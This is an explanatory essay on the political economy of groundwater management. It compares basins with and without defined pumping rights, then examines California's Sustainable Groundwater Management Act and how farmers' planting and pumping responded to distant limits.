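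To test the model, Ayres, Edwards and Libecap compared the 31 basins that had defined rights with 17 critically overdrawn basins that had none. The two groups had similar predicted benefits from control. The overdrawn basins were nearly three times as large on average, had more than three times as many wells and contained a more even mix of farm and other wells. Each of these features made defined rights less likely, although the sample is too small to show which matters most. The measure of benefits is also indirect, because it relies on the characteristics of basins where users had already chosen some form of management.

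The basins that chose control therefore tend to be places where water is valuable and agreement is relatively easy to reach, such as fast-growing cities. Their average net gain probably exceeds what a typical basin could achieve. Some uncontrolled basins may have just as much to gain, before counting the costs of reaching agreement, but be unable to agree. Zhao suggests that comparisons of water levels are biased in the opposite direction, because the basins most likely to go to court were already in trouble. If so, a simple comparison would understate how much the settlements helped.

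### Waiting for limits in the Central Valley

California's 2014 Sustainable Groundwater Management Act (SGMA) requires local agencies to stabilise groundwater in overdrawn basins by 2040 or 2042, and the state can take over if they fail. *The Political Economy of Groundwater Management* (Bruno, Hagerty and Wardle, 2023) argues that the law makes it easier for groundwater users to reach agreement by requiring shared water accounts, helping to pay for management plans and giving agencies power to meter wells and charge fees. The law also removes the option of doing nothing.

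About 60 percent of the plans propose or consider fees, and almost half set individual pumping allowances. Bruno and colleagues found more active management where depletion was severe and users were similar. Unlike in the earlier comparison of overdrawn basins, having more bargaining parties did not make action less likely, perhaps because the law required them to negotiate.

A deadline decades away could encourage users to pump more before it arrives, but *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons* (Bruno and Hagerty, 2025) argues that this happens only if they were already saving water. Saving water now makes later pumping cheaper. A future limit reduces how much a farm can pump later, so the farm gains less from saving and pumps more now. A farm that shares its aquifer with many others saves very little even without a limit, so a future limit should barely change how much it pumps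 now.

In the first section's aquifer, a sole owner would initially count about $21 of user cost per 1,000 cubic metres, while each of ten competing farms would count about $2. If a future limit halved both amounts, the sole owner would pump nearly a fifth more now and the competing farms only about 1 percent more. The expected limit also makes new wells and orchards less attractive, which could reduce pumping before the limit applies.

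Bruno and Hagerty tested whether the prospect of cuts led farmers mainly to rush to pump or to invest less. They compared farmland within 15 kilometres of the boundaries between 73 pairs of neighbouring districts, where one district faced larger future cuts than the other. They found no detectable difference in new wells, orchard planting or estimated water use after the districts published their plans. The two effects could have cancelled out in water use, but drilling and planting should still have declined, and they didn't. Bruno and Hagerty conclude that farmers either doubted the limits or gave little weight to events so far ahead. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar in 2040 was worth about 8 cents in 2014.

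On average, districts with larger cuts had to save only 0.12 acre-feet per acre more than their neighbours, about 4 percent of what crops there use. The estimate for orchards is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable increase in planting.

Later data suggest that farmers responded once the rules became concrete. Hauck and Kishore (2026), in *Dynamic Land Use in Critically Overdrafted Basins in California*, find that the share of cropped land in young orchards and vines fell by about 4.4 percentage points in critically overdrawn areas in 2022, the first full crop year after plans there took effect. The drop continued in 2023. Bruno and Hagerty's crop data end in 2021, so the two results are compatible.

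Perennial crops, mostly trees and vines, expanded by nearly 50 percent after the law passed. The farm-data newsletter agdatanews, in *Could SGMA's Gradual Introduction Have Been Bad for Almond Growers?*, argues that the long transition gave growers time to overinvest. The comparison of neighbouring districts suggests that the distant deadline failed to discourage planting, but it does not show that the law caused it, since high almond prices encouraged planting everywhere. An orchard can last for 20 to 40 years, so planting one makes later cuts in pumping more expensive. According to PPIC, a Californian policy institute, perennials now cover more than 60 percent of irrigated cropland in the San Joaquin Valley, where future limits could take more than 500,000 acres out of production by 2040.

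Land prices are mixed evidence of who will bear that cost. Hauck and Kishore find no significant discount on land in critically overdrawn areas through 2023. The trade publication Agri-Pulse reports that appraisers and lenders have since described widespread declines in the value of orchards and vineyards that depend on overdrawn aquifers. Weak crop prices also contributed, so not all of the decline is a cost of regulation.

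Growers also worry that the rules will keep changing. JCS Marketing (2026), a farm publisher, describes a seven-year study in the Tulare Lake Basin that found growers adapt most when groundwater rules are transparent and predictable. An agency can make its rules predictable without fixing the quota, by publishing a formula that sets each year's allowance from the water level and the river supply. A grower would not know the allowance for 2035, but could work out what it would be in a drought before deciding whether to plant an orchard.
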